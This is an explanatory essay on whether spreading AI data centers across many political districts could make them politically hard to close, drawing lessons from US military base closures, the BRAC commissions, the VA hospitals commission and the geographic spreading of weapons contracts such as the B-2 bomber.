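# How spreading AI infrastructure across political constituencies affects the power to shut it down

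## How local benefits can block a closure

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centers, large buildings full of specialized computers that use a lot of electricity. Each data center brings its host community construction work, some permanent jobs and, usually, tax revenue. A government may later want to shut one down, perhaps because a model has proved dangerous or because the site strains the power grid. The community could then lose jobs and tax revenue, which gives both its residents and the politician who represents them a reason to oppose the closure.

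The more places AI companies build in, the more politicians have a reason to object to a closure, and if they build in hundreds, the objectors may add up to a majority. A politician's constituency is the voters, workers, firms and local governments whose interests he or she answers for, usually within one district or state. No published study appears to measure the effect for AI directly, so the evidence comes by analogy from cases such as military bases, weapons and subsidies. The analogy to military bases is imperfect because the government owns them, while private companies own most data centers.

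### Four kinds of shutdown

People who talk about "shutting down AI" may have any of four acts in mind, and the acts need different people's consent.

The narrowest kind of shutdown is stopping a model. Shutdown capability is the technical ability to do this, or to cut the model's computing power, on command. The company that runs the model can normally do so without asking anyone. A government that wants to overrule the company needs the legal power to order a shutdown. If the company has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), stopping it also requires everyone who holds a copy to comply.

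The operator can also power down a site temporarily. In an emergency, the electric utility may be able to do so too, if its contract or the law allows. A temporary shutdown leaves the building, the tax base and probably most of the jobs in place, so the host community has little reason to fight it.

Closing a site permanently (decommissioning it) takes away its local benefits. A private owner can choose to close a site, but a government that wants to force the owner to close it needs some power over the site, such as a permit it can revoke, and may have to pay compensation.

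Ending a program or subsidy removes money but leaves the building standing. If a statute created the subsidy, the legislature has to repeal it, normally with the executive's signature. If the statute set an expiry date, the subsidy ends unless its defenders have the votes to renew it.

One model may run in dozens of data centers, and one data center may serve many models. An operator can therefore stop a model without any district losing jobs, or close a data center while its models keep running elsewhere. Local benefits should have the most influence on decisions about permanent closures and subsidies. They therefore affect decommissionability, which is how feasible it is technically, legally, financially and politically to take something permanently out of service.

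The rules on who must consent to a closure can matter more than how much the local area would lose. The clearest evidence comes from American military bases. *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* (Twight, 1989) traces their history through three decades. Between 1960 and 1969, the Department of Defense announced 954 closures and other changes and carried out all but two, despite protests from the affected legislators. In 1976, Congress passed a law that required advance notice, environmental review and a detailed justification for each major closure. Legislators could then contest every step, and they controlled the construction money that a closure needed. No major base closed between 1977 and 1988.

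Districts presumably valued their payrolls as much in 1965 as in 1980. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 954 actions included many small installations (one 1965 announcement covered 127, of which only 16 had more than 250 staff), while the later figure counts only major bases. But size alone is unlikely to explain a drop from almost all being carried out to none.

### Why a few beneficiaries can beat many payers

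Distributive politics is the politics of spending that benefits particular places while everyone shares the cost. The standard account of why such spending lasts starts with the economist Mancur Olson. When a group would gain from political action, each member gets the benefit whether or not he helped to win it, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. This problem grows with the size of the group. In *Collective Action*, Olson (2008) explains that in a group of ten identical members, one who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit his action produces, and in a group of a million, he gets a millionth. Small groups can therefore negotiate joint action, but large ones, such as taxpayers or consumers, mostly stay unorganized unless they find "selective incentives", which are rewards only for members who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. For example, a union can make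 membership a condition of employment.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that a small industry will often win a tax loophole at the expense of millions of taxpayers, even under majority rule. He also argued that single industries have outsized power over questions that matter mainly to them, but that business as a whole does not, because it faces other large organized groups on questions that divide the nation. By analogy, a handful of data center owners should do well in a dispute over an obscure tax rule, but less well once the nation is divided over AI itself.

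Olson's argument explains who lobbies but not how they get enough votes, since ten districts with a great deal at stake still have only ten votes. To explain the votes, political scientists use a model from Barry Weingast's *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms* (1979). Earlier theory predicted that a bare majority would share the spending among its own districts and leave the rest to pay, but studies of Congress kept finding near-unanimous coalitions, a pattern known as universalism. In Weingast's model, legislators do not know in advance whether they will be in the bare majority, and all of them can expect to do better under a rule that includes everyone.

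An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each of 435 districts has a project that is worth $30 million to the district and costs the treasury $20 million. If a bare majority of 218 passes only its own projects, every district pays about $10 million in tax. Districts in the majority net about $20 million each, and the others lose about $10 million each. With roughly even odds of being in the majority, a legislator can expect an average net gain of about $5 million for the district. If all 435 projects pass, each district pays $20 million in tax and is certain to net $10 million.

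The record fits this logic poorly. *Universalism and the Electoral Connection* (Stein and Bickers 1994) found only weak evidence that distributive programs spread their benefits to all. Most of the programs in its data did not reach a majority of districts, according to a review of this and later work by the political scientist Diana Evans, *Pork Barrel Politics* (2011). In another study that Evans described, water projects of the Army Corps of Engineers went to more than 90 percent of districts, but most other kinds of earmark (money that legislators direct to a named project) went to a minority. *The Distributive Politics of Grants-in-Aid* (Rosenstiel 2024) studied 37 federal education programs over four decades and found that changes to their formulas left some states worse off, which a norm of sharing with everyone should have prevented. Programs that reach most districts are unusual,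 so universalism is better read as an incentive that operates in some programs than as a habit of Congress.

A program can also gain defenders over time through policy feedback, in which a policy already in force creates groups that defend or attack it. The American Farm Bureau Federation, whose history Olson recounts, is an interest group that grew out of a government program. From 1914 the federal government helped to pay for "county agents" who taught farmers better methods, and many states would fund an agent only where farmers had formed an association. Those associations combined into a national federation in 1919, and by 1921 it had 466,000 members and a lobby.

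Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, argued that policies create "spoils", which give beneficiaries a motive to organize, and lead people to make commitments that are hard to undo. Postwar American housing and transport policy, for example, encouraged families and firms to invest in suburbs, and those investments limited the choices of later governments. A county that has used data center taxes to hire teachers would be in an analogous position, though Pierson did not write about AI. He also noted that new policies can provoke opposition, as business regulation did in the early 1970s. He judged that existing research offered good illustrations of how policies affect interest groups but did not show how common such effects are.

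### Political engineering

Benefits can spread by accident or through a bargain among legislators, but a contractor or an agency can also arrange it. Political engineering means placing contracts or sites in many districts so that a program becomes hard to cancel. The web page *Defense Power Games*, which introduces a report by the military reformer Franklin Spinney, pairs it with "front loading", which means understating a weapon's full cost to get it approved. Front loading gets a program started, then political engineering protects it once the real cost emerges. *Business as Usual Building New Bomber*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes Spinney describing the aim as giving local interests the power "to punish Congress" if it tries to end a major program.

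The term implies intent, which is hard to prove. A firm may use suppliers in forty states because the good suppliers are there, and an AI company may build in many states because it is short of land and power. Legislators could vote the same way whatever the company's motive.

### A worked example with 435 districts

How far does spreading a program across districts protect it? Suppose a program costs $10 billion a year, shared equally by taxpayers in the 435 US House districts, or about $23 million per district. It pays out $6.9 billion in wages and contracts, split equally among the districts that host it. Assume it has no other value to anyone, and that each member votes according to their district's net gain.

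| Host districts | Payout to each host | Net result for each host | Net result for every other district | Vote to keep the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $690 million | +$667 million | −$23 million | Fails, 10 to 425 |
| 230 | $30 million | +$7 million | −$23 million | Passes, 230 to 205 |
| 300 | $23 million | just above zero | −$23 million | Passes, 300 to 135 |
| 435 | $16 million | −$7 million | (none) | Fails, 0 to 435 |

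The program wastes $3.1 billion a year in every row, but it survives only when it has between 218 and about 300 hosts. Fewer than 218 hosts lack a majority, and once there are more than about 300, each host's share is smaller than its tax bill, so the hosts would rather have the money back.

In general, suppose a program costs *C*, pays out *B* locally and has *n* hosts among *N* districts. A host gains only if its share of the payout, *B*/*n*, is larger than its share of the cost, *C*/*N*, so *n* must be smaller than *N* × *B*/*C*. A majority of districts can gain only if *B* is more than about half of *C*. If the program had paid out $5 billion instead of $6.9 billion, no equal division could have saved it. If *B* exceeds *C*, as in Weingast's model, there is no upper limit on *n* and all 435 districts can gain.

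The example fits a subsidy better than a privately funded data center, because taxpayers elsewhere do not pay for a private building. The rest of the country does bear a share of any tax waiver, any rise in power bills and whatever danger the models pose, but nobody can reduce that share to a figure like $23 million a district.

### What the example leaves out

The upper limit of 300 is probably the least trustworthy number here, because voters can see a payroll but not their district's share of a saving. As Evans explained, politicians treat money spent in a district as a benefit even when the project costs more than it is worth, because the costs are dispersed and normally invisible. If House members count the payout and ignore the tax bill, the program spread over all 435 districts becomes the safest of the four.

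Vote trading weakens the lower limit. The ten hosts in the first row together gain about $6.7 billion. They need 208 more votes to reach 218, and compensating those districts would take about $4.8 billion in favors on other bills, which the hosts could in principle afford. This may be partly why programs that reach a minority of districts survive.

Committee membership also matters. Twight cited a study of Army and Air Force bases between 1952 and 1974 in which installations without a representative on the military committees were more than twice as likely to close as the others. Rosenstiel, however, found an advantage only in the Senate, where committee chairs' states gained extra education money. Party interests can conflict with local ones or make use of them. Evans reported that party had no visible influence on how highway projects were distributed in the 1987 and 1991 bills but a strong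 influence in 1998. She also described evidence that House members whose party most often overrode their policy preferences received the most generous grants, which suggests that local funding can win votes for the party line.

A presidential veto lowers the number of hosts a program needs. If a president who wants to keep the program vetoes its repeal, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override, so 146 House members are enough to save it. In 1976 President Ford vetoed an early version of the base-closure restrictions. The House voted to override the veto, but the attempt failed in the Senate, where 51 senators supported it.

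Each of the 230 hosts in the second row comes out only $7 million ahead. If residents think the local harm from noise, water use or higher electricity prices exceeds that amount, the host district joins the opposition. A data center might provoke this reaction, though a military base seldom does.

It is also doubtful that members vote on local gain. Rebecca Thorpe, a political scientist, noted in *The American Warfare State* that most quantitative studies find no systematic link between the defense money a district receives and its member's support for military spending. She argued that these studies should measure how much a district depends on the money rather than how much it receives. In a 2014 University of Washington interview, *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State*, she explained that she found the effect in places with few other employers.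 A contract in a remote county may therefore secure more loyalty than a larger one in a big city with a mixed economy.

### Predictions that past closures can test

If breadth protects a program, programs with beneficiaries in most districts should survive votes that more concentrated programs lose, and members from host districts should cross party lines to save them. If a widely spread program were cancelled and its host districts' own representatives voted against it, that would be strong evidence against this claim. If Thorpe is right, the number of hosts should matter less than how much each depends on the money, so a few very dependent places should resist a closure more strongly than many less dependent ones.

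Twight's history suggests that whether local interests can block a closure depends on the rule for approving it. The same interests should lose where an executive can close a site alone and win where the legislature must approve each closure separately. Where the vote is on a whole list, as under the later base-closure commission, their chances should fall somewhere in between. Under any of these rules, loud protest is poor evidence of blocking power, because a legislator may gain by resisting a closure he knows he cannot stop.

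Policy feedback implies that sites with years of local investment behind them should be harder to close than sites still under construction, and that planned sites should be the easiest to refuse. This prediction fails if the harms become visible before the benefits. More sites would then mean more opponents, and spreading AI infrastructure would make it easier to shut down.

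## Military base closures and the veterans' hospitals commission

The United States used three different rules for approving military base closures in thirty years, and representatives of the host districts objected under all three. Base closures are therefore a good test of how much the approval rule matters.

### How Congress stopped closures

In 1961 President Kennedy told his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to look for bases the military no longer needed. Twight counts 73 installations that McNamara marked for closure in 1961, 33 in 1963, 63 in April 1964 and 95 more on November 19, 1964, two weeks after the presidential election. That last announcement infuriated Congress. In 1965 it passed a bill that imposed a 120-day wait and let the executive propose closures only between January and April. President Johnson vetoed it, and Congress settled for a 30-day wait at the larger bases.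 The new rule barely slowed the Pentagon, which announced 341 closures and realignments on a single day in March 1970 (a realignment moves units or jobs away from a base without closing it).

More lists followed as the Vietnam War wound down, with 274 actions in 1973 and 147 candidates in 1976. Congress responded with the 1976 law on notice and review, and in 1977 made it permanent as section 2687 of title 10 of the US Code. The law still allowed closures, but the Pentagon first had to tell Congress that a base was a "candidate". It then had to study the environmental effects, which took at least a year, send Congress a detailed justification of its final decision, and wait another 60 days.

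The early warning and the environmental study were the main obstacles to closing bases. *Running for Cover* (Brito, 2010) quotes an account by Richard Armey, a Republican congressman from Texas, in which a study could take two years and cost over $1 million. Any legislator or organized group of residents could then go to court to demand that the military redo it, and could find fault with the second version too. This gave the town several years to organize.

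The law also changed what voters could expect. In the 1960s, a member of Congress who lost a base could truthfully say that he had no power to save it. Brito argues that after 1977 stopping a closure was so easy that no representative could risk letting one through. Defense Secretary Harold Brown proposed 85 closures and realignments in 1978 and 157 realignments in 1979. Congress fought them, and the Pentagon submitted no new lists until 1985. A modest reform that year dropped the "candidate" stage but had no effect. When the Air Force named Mather Air Force Base in California for closure, Congress promptly banned any spending even to study the idea. The Army proposed closing a laboratory in Watertown, Massachusetts, then withdrew the proposal and blamed faulty data. A defense official told Twight that the real reason was pressure from the state's legislators.

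Members of Congress wanted to protect payrolls, but they also feared that a president would use closures to punish opponents. Johnson had a reputation for closing Air Force bases in districts that voted against him, and according to some reports, Nixon closed bases in Massachusetts in 1973 because it was the only state he had lost. These stories are closer to reputation than to proof, but Brito gives distrust of the executive as a major reason that Armey's first bill for an independent closure commission failed in the House in 1987, by 197 votes to 192. Any replacement for the 1977 rules had to constrain the president as well as Congress.

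### A list that nobody can amend

Armey's second bill passed in October 1988 and created a single commission for a single round. In 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney tried to return to the old method by issuing his own list of bases to close. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, rejected it because too many of the bases were in Democratic districts. Congress then passed the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990, which governed the rounds of 1991, 1993 and 1995 and, with amendments, the 2005 round. The process is known as BRAC, for Base Realignment and Closure. *Military Base Closures*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, sets out the steps.

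1. The Pentagon publishes its criteria before it names any base. In 1991 these were military value, return on investment, and the impact on communities and the environment. Congress had a month to reject them, at a time when no member could be sure which bases they would condemn.
2. The defense secretary sends the commission a list of proposed closures and realignments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checks the list and the reasoning behind it.
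3. The commission reviews the list and may add or remove bases. The president appoints its members with the Senate's consent, after consulting the leaders of both parties in Congress. Local objections now go to people who do not need the district's votes, and it is up to the objectors to show why their base should stay open.
4. The president accepts or rejects the whole list. After a rejection the commission can revise it once, and a second rejection ends the round. A president cannot spare an ally's base or add an enemy's.
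5. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution. If it does not, the Pentagon must close the bases, normally within six years.

In the last step, the closures go ahead unless both chambers of Congress pass a resolution against them. Congress does not have to vote to approve them, an arrangement Brito calls "silent approval". The president can veto the resolution, and probably would, since he has just approved the list. Opponents therefore need enough votes to override him, so the veto, which can save a spending program from repeal, here protects the closures.

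The ban on amendments prevents a different maneuver, in which members trade votes to remove their own bases from the list. Suppose a list names thirty bases in thirty districts. If members could amend it, each of the thirty representatives could offer support on another bill in exchange for votes to remove one base, and each deal would shorten the list. When Congress must accept or reject the whole list, a member can save his own base only by persuading Congress to save the other twenty-nine too, and the 405 House members with no bases on the list have little reason to agree. The first list named 86 bases for complete closure, and in 1989 the House defeated a resolution to reject it by 381 votes to 43.

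The 1988 law let the Pentagon close the listed bases without following the 1977 rules. Both that law and the 1990 act also set up a closure account to receive the proceeds of land sales. The Pentagon could use this money to build whatever the displaced units needed, so legislators could no longer block a closure simply by withholding construction money.

BRAC also let members of Congress publicly fight a closure without stopping it. Phil Gramm, a Texas senator and early supporter of the idea, described the appeal at a 1985 hearing. He imagined pleading for a Texas base and lying down in front of the bulldozers, until an aide dragged him clear at the last moment. Voters would then say that "it was like the Alamo. He was with us until the last second." Arlen Specter, a senator from Pennsylvania, later did something similar. He voted for the bill that created the 1991 commission, then sued when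 the commission listed the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard for closure, and eventually argued the case before the Supreme Court himself. He lost, but Brito reports that he won praise at home for trying.

Overseas bases are a useful comparison because no member of Congress represents them. The 1977 restrictions never applied to them, and the 1990 act excluded them from the commission's work. In that act, Congress urged the defense secretary to end operations abroad at his own discretion, "at the earliest opportunity". The end of the Cold War partly explains this urgency, but it had also left the country with surplus bases at home.

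### What five rounds closed and saved

The first four commissions recommended closing 98 major bases and hundreds of smaller installations. The 2005 round closed another 24 major bases, according to GAO's *Military Bases* (2013). The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) reports that the five rounds covered 424 bases or parts of bases, including realignments and partial closures, and cut the Pentagon's infrastructure by an average of about 5 percent each, measured by replacement cost.

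The military's need for bases changed as well as the rule. The first four rounds came as the Cold War ended and the forces shrank, so the military had more bases to spare than in the early 1980s, when its budget was growing fast. But falling need cannot explain the whole pattern, because the Pentagon asked for closures in 1978 and 1979, under the 1977 rules, and did not get them.

The closures saved money, but the amount is uncertain. GAO's *Military Base Closures* reported Pentagon data showing about $28.9 billion in net savings from the first four rounds through 2003, and about $7 billion a year expected after that. It called the estimates imprecise because the services had not kept them up to date. The Pentagon later put recurring savings at $12 billion a year, but GAO concluded in a 2022 audit that the underlying estimates were probably no longer valid, and the Pentagon admitted that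 it lacked complete records. Spending on the five rounds reached $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50% more than the commissions had forecast, partly because of environmental cleanup.

The 2005 round did worst. GAO's *Military Bases* (2005) reports that the Pentagon submitted 222 recommendations that year and expected to save nearly $50 billion over twenty years. The commission thought that figure was "vastly overestimated" and made its own, lower forecast. GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) checked how accurate the commission's forecast had been.

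| 2005 round | Commission's forecast | GAO's figure in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | $21 billion | $35.1 billion |
| Yearly savings once complete | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Net value over 20 years | $35.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Recommendations that lose money over 20 years | 30 of 182 | 75 of 182 |

The cost of the 2005 round rose 67 percent, or 53 percent after adjusting for inflation. Most of the increase beyond inflation came from construction. Earlier rounds had mainly got rid of surplus property, but the Pentagon used this one to reorganize itself, moving headquarters, merging hospitals and building new homes for troops returning from abroad. The cost of moving the Walter Reed Army Medical Center in Washington to new buildings in Maryland and Virginia grew from about $1 billion to $2.7 billion.

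These results show a weakness in the all-or-nothing rule, which keeps local members from blocking good recommendations but also keeps Congress from removing bad ones. The commission itself forecast that 30 of the 182 recommendations would lose money. GAO also found that the Pentagon had bundled separate moves into single recommendations without giving the cost of each move, so legislators could not easily tell what they were letting through.

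### Whether politics still shaped the lists

Brito's evidence of political influence comes largely from a 2003 dissertation by Brian Kehl. In 1993 someone leaked the Pentagon's draft list to the *New York Times* about a week before the commission was due to receive it. Members of Congress lobbied hard that week, and three California bases came off the list, including McClellan Air Force Base in Sacramento. Kehl also looked at the bases that the commissions themselves removed. In 1991 the commission removed four of the 31 major bases the Pentagon wanted to close, and three of the four were in states with a senator on the Armed Services Committee. In 1993 it removed nine, eight of them in states with a senator on that committee or the defense appropriations panel. In 1995 it removed five, all in such states.

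The pattern is suggestive, but it would be more informative alongside the same figure for the bases that stayed on the lists. The two Senate panels draw members from many states, and senators from states with large bases have good reason to seek those seats, so a fair number of the bases that closed probably had a senator on one of the panels too. Beaulier, Hall and Lynch (2011), in *The impact of political factors on military base closures*, tested for political influence on the 2005 closings and found no evidence of it. Their study covers only one round, and a null result cannot rule out a few favors. The two studies are consistent with influence saving some borderline bases while most of each list went through. In 1991, for example, 27 of the 31 major bases stayed on the list.

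Politicians behaved as if influence mattered. Government Executive's *BRAC Breakdown* (2005), an opinion column, recalled that President Clinton tried to avoid signing the "death warrant" for McClellan in 1995, when California was vital to his reelection. But he approved the list, and no president has ever sent one back. In the 2004 Senate race in South Dakota, a newspaper advertisement for Republican John Thune warned that a vote for his opponent, Tom Daschle, "may well be a vote to close Ellsworth", the state's Air Force base. Thune won. Roll Call's *First the BRAC List, Then the Recriminations* (2005) reported that after the Pentagon's list came out in May 2005, he told CNN that the process was "insulated from politics". Daschle's party accused him of flip-flopping.

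### Communities after a closure

Host communities seem to have fared better than their representatives' speeches suggested, though the evidence is fairly thin. The Congressional Research Service, in a history last updated in 2004, judged that "many, but by no means all" communities appeared to be succeeding in replacing the lost jobs and finding new uses for the land. Congress helped by amending the closure laws several times to let towns acquire land below cost and keep furniture and equipment, and to pay for planning advice. GAO put federal redevelopment assistance in the first four rounds at $1.9 billion, which the Pentagon left out of its savings figures. Much of the recovery also took place during the long boom of the 1990s, when a town with an empty airfield had better prospects than it would have in a recession.

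Disposing of the land was often the slowest part of closing a base. By 2023 the Pentagon had disposed of all the property at about 90 percent of the sites, but 42 sites still had land awaiting disposal at least eighteen years after the decision to close them. Contamination is one cause of the delay. Between 2018 and 2024 Congress provided about $1 billion more than the Pentagon had requested for old closure sites, mainly to speed up the cleanup of radioactive material and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

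Some host communities have come to prefer a formal closure round to gradual cuts. The Association of Defense Communities lobbies for places with a large military presence, and according to Adam Smith, then the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, its members were telling Congress to "do a BRAC". He said they thought the existing "death by a thousand cuts" was worse, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A base that loses its staff a few hundred at a time brings in less money every year, and the town presumably gets neither the land nor the aid that comes with a closure. If that is right, a local veto over closing a site does not guarantee the jobs there.

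### Why there has been no sixth round

Authority for the last round expired in 2006, and the standing rules have applied since. They now cover closures of any base with at least 300 authorized civilian jobs. The Pentagon asked for a new round in every budget request for fiscal years 2013 through 2018, and Congress refused each time.

BRAC moved the local veto to an earlier stage. A single district can do almost nothing once a round begins, but Congress must first pass a law to authorize the round. In 1988 and 1990, members could vote for such a law in the hope that the list would name bases in other districts. The same uncertainty can also discourage a new round, because a member with a base at home can avoid the risk of losing it by doing nothing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lack of BRAC Hinders Investment*, Ash Carter, defense secretary under President Obama, said that Congress had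 stopped base closures "for obvious reasons".

Members of both parties gave other reasons for opposing another round of closures, and some of them were good. Claire McCaskill, the Missouri Democrat who chaired the responsible Senate panel, said the Pentagon had failed to make "a convincing case" that another round would benefit taxpayers and there was "absolutely no room for compromise", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The House Republican Rob Wittman thought more closures would "harm military power". In 2017 the first Trump administration asked for a round in 2021, and the Republican senator James Inhofe called it "a bad idea", according to *Inhofe* (Gould, 2017).

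The Pentagon's own data gave weak support to its requests for more base closures. In 2017 it told Congress that 22 percent of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to provide a reasonable estimate. A new method in 2020 produced no overall percentage and showed that the Navy and Marine Corps were mostly short of space. In 2025 the active-duty Army reported about two million square feet of excess space in some places and a shortage of about two million in others. GAO's *Military Bases* (2018) also found that the Pentagon had generally not measured whether the 2005 round achieved its goals. Even a legislator with no base to protect could have voted no because of this record, so the refusals are weaker evidence of local self-interest than the deadlock of the 1980s.

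The Pentagon has not requested another round of base closures since 2017, and Congress had authorized none as of February 2026, according to GAO's record of its open recommendations. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead invited governors to compete for a new base for up to 25,000 service members (Chu, 2026, *Trump Pentagon launches competition for America's next great military base*). It would be the first newly built domestic base since the 1980s, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants states to bid on the 'next great American base'* (2026).

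The Pentagon also wants to bypass Congress when it sells property. It has asked for authority to sell real estate itself after giving the defense committees 14 days' notice, and to lease back, for up to 50 years, any property it still needs. The proceeds could go to missile defense, AI data centers, or other uses (Bennet, 2026, *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*).

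The methods of 1977 still work on a small scale. The Army announced in 2025 that it would close 29 of its museums because of upkeep costs and short staffing. Congress required a detailed review and notice of any closure, and the Army halted the closures in April 2026, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Army Museum Closure Halted* (2026). Kime's *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities* (2026) reported that House members drafted a provision in June to halt closures and cuts at military hospitals and clinics.

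### The veterans' hospitals commission

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for about nine million enrolled veterans. Many of the hospitals were built when patients stayed for weeks, and demand has since shifted toward outpatient care. In 2004 a commission the department had appointed recommended closing some facilities and building others. Anthony Principi, who was secretary at the time, later testified that Congress did not have to take the package as a whole. Congress accepted some of the new hospitals and clinics and rejected most of the closures and changes of mission.

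Congress tried to fix this in 2018 by borrowing from BRAC. Hatch (2021) describes the design in *Veterans Affairs Asset and Infrastructure Review Act*. The VA secretary would draw up a list of facilities to close, modernize or build. A nine-member Asset and Infrastructure Review Commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold hearings and submit a final list. The president would have to accept or reject the entire list. If accepted, it would take effect unless Congress passed a joint resolution against it within 45 days.

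The list came out in March 2022, six weeks late. It proposed closing more than 30 medical centers and 172 outpatient clinics, about a fifth of all such clinics, and opening new hospitals and many more specialty clinics. The commission that was supposed to receive it was not yet in place. Nominations had been due in May 2021, but President Biden had named nobody by mid-December and did not name the ninth nominee until June 2022. *Thune, Rounds, Colleagues Announce End of VA AIR Commission* (2022), from the Office of Sen. John Thune, lists the twelve senators who announced on June 27 that the process did not have their support and would not move forward. They were seven Democrats and five Republicans from seven states, including both senators from five of those states. Three of these pairs, from Montana, Ohio and West Virginia, had one senator from each party, which fits the prediction that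 local benefits override party on closures.

Twelve senators could not have stopped a finished list of closures, which would have taken effect unless Congress acted against it. But the process could not continue without a commission, and the Senate had to confirm the commission's members. The Senate ended the process by not acting on the nominations. One of the twelve senators, Jon Tester, chaired the committee that handled them. Thune and his fellow South Dakotan Mike Rounds had introduced a bill in May to abolish the commission, but unlike blocking the nominations, that would have required the approval of both chambers and the president's signature.

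BRAC commissioners under the 1990 law also needed the Senate's consent, so the gap was not new, but the order of events made it much more dangerous in 2022. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci named the first BRAC commissioners in May 1988, before Congress had passed that year's base-closure law and seven months before the commission recommended any closures. Senators therefore judged the panel without knowing which bases it would close. In 2022 they already had the list of hospitals when they considered the nominees. A closure commission for AI sites would run the same risk if its members needed confirmation after the list of sites was public.

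The opponents had a case on the merits. Government Executive's *Senators Spike a Plan to Close Hundreds of VA Facilities* reported complaints from both parties that the department had used data from before the pandemic, relied too heavily on private providers and neglected veterans in remote areas. The American Federation of Government Employees, the union for most VA workers, estimated that the plan would displace or relocate more than 50,000 jobs. The department replied that it would have more staff overall once the new facilities opened. Its secretary, Denis McDonough, promised updated data and said he hoped the commission would make changes.

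It is uncertain whether the commission could have corrected the list. The law let it change a recommendation only if that recommendation departed substantially from the published criteria, so senators who thought the data were outdated had some reason to doubt that the commission would start again with new data. Outdated data might have justified a delay while the department updated its figures, but the twelve senators ended the process altogether. Thune's office told South Dakotans that this had stopped cuts to services at VA facilities in Hot Springs, Sioux Falls, Sturgis and Wagner.

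## Weapons and rockets built in many congressional districts

A military base is fixed in one place, but a weapons contractor can buy parts from districts whose representatives' votes it needs. Contractors have good reason to consider Congress when choosing suppliers, because the rules make a weapon easier to stop than a base. A base stays open until someone closes it, while a production line needs new money every year, so opponents can stop production by keeping that money out of the budget, without passing a law against it.

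### Understating the cost, then spreading the work

The best-known account of how programs survive this yearly test comes from Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst. His 1990 report, *Defense Power Games*, describes understating costs and scattering subcontracts as two parts of one strategy. Spinney (2002) later told a House subcommittee that his views drew on 33 years of experience, including more than seven as an Air Force officer.

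Understating costs works because the Pentagon plans five years ahead but Congress pays for one year at a time. In the 1970s and 1980s, Spinney wrote, planners assumed that the defense budget would grow faster than it had before, that spending on new weapons would grow fastest of all, and that each weapon would get cheaper as production sped up. On those assumptions, many programs fit into the plan, each starting with a small sum. When Congress provided less than planned and costs rose, the Pentagon seldom cancelled programs. Instead, it bought fewer weapons each year, which raised the price of each one. The plan for 1983 to 1987, for example, included 390 F-15 fighters whose unit cost would fall by 26 percent. Congress paid for 207, and by 1987 each one cost 4 percent more than in 1983.

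Spinney thought complicated weapons suited both tactics. The costs of these weapons are harder to predict, so a low estimate is easier to defend, and they have more parts, which means more subcontracts to hand out.

His best evidence that officials did this on purpose comes from John Lehman, then secretary of the Navy, who told a seminar in December 1982 that it was "too late" to stop the plan for a 600-ship fleet because "we front-loaded the budget". But Lehman was wrong. Congress provided $305 billion less over five years than the 1983 plan assumed, and the Navy never reached 600 ships.

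Costs can also rise without anyone intending it. GAO's *Status of the B-2 Bomber Program* (1990) attributes the stealth bomber's rising price partly to underestimated material costs, which fits Spinney's account. It also cites an unfinished design at the start of manufacturing and the overlap between development and production, which look more like haste. Gounatidis's *How Does the Political Nature of the Defense Acquisition Process Affect Cost* (2006) used regression on 193 major weapons programs from 1970 to 2002 and found larger cost overruns when defense manufacturing was spread more widely across the country. That also fits Spinney's account, but complexity could explain it, since a more complicated weapon would probably need more suppliers and cost more than expected.

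A low early estimate can protect a program even if no jobs are at stake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock*, critics of the B-2 complained that the Air Force had committed $22 billion before it told taxpayers that the whole fleet would cost $70 billion. Suppose a legislator thinks the fleet is worth $60 billion. If she knew the full price at the start, she would vote no. Once $22 billion has been spent, finishing the fleet costs only another $48 billion, so she should vote yes. Whenever an expensive program survives, the reason may therefore be the money already spent rather than local jobs, and that reason applies equally to members with no suppliers in their districts.

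The Air Force probably did not want to hide the B-2's price. Verne Orr, the Air Force secretary, recommended publishing the budget in 1984, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger refused then and again in 1985. Weinberger said he wanted to keep the figures from the Soviets. Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, said dozens of members of Congress had known all the details anyway.

### The B-2 and its 383 districts

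Writers on political engineering often cite the figure that work on the B-2 bomber reached 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts. In *Defense Power Games*, Spinney traced it to a USA Today article of July 26, 1989. Some members of Congress had begun to organize against the bomber that month, and Northrop, its main contractor, responded by releasing previously classified data that showed tens of thousands of jobs at risk. Ron Dellums, a California Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, complained that the plane "starts to get shopped like a piece of meat". Welch denied that politics had influenced the timing of the Air Force's own disclosures, saying it had announced its plan to declassify before the opposition appeared.

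The figure therefore comes from the company that stood to lose the contract, and it counts a district whether the work there is a factory or a small order for parts. The money was much more concentrated, with California alone due to receive $25.1 billion of the $70 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the other 45 states shared the rest equally, each would get about $1 billion over the life of the program, a useful sum but probably too small for most senators to expect to lose an election over it.

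The B-2 program was also cut heavily, even though its work was spread across 383 congressional districts. *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States* quotes the journalist James Fallows, who wrote that the program's opponents "got nowhere" once the 383 districts became known. But Defense Secretary Cheney cut the planned fleet from 132 to 75 in April 1990. That summer the House refused to pay for any bombers beyond the 15 that Congress had already funded, and the Senate halved the administration's request. The Air Force ended up with 21, as the military news site Sandboxx recounts. The collapse of the Soviet Union had removed much of the reason for the plane.

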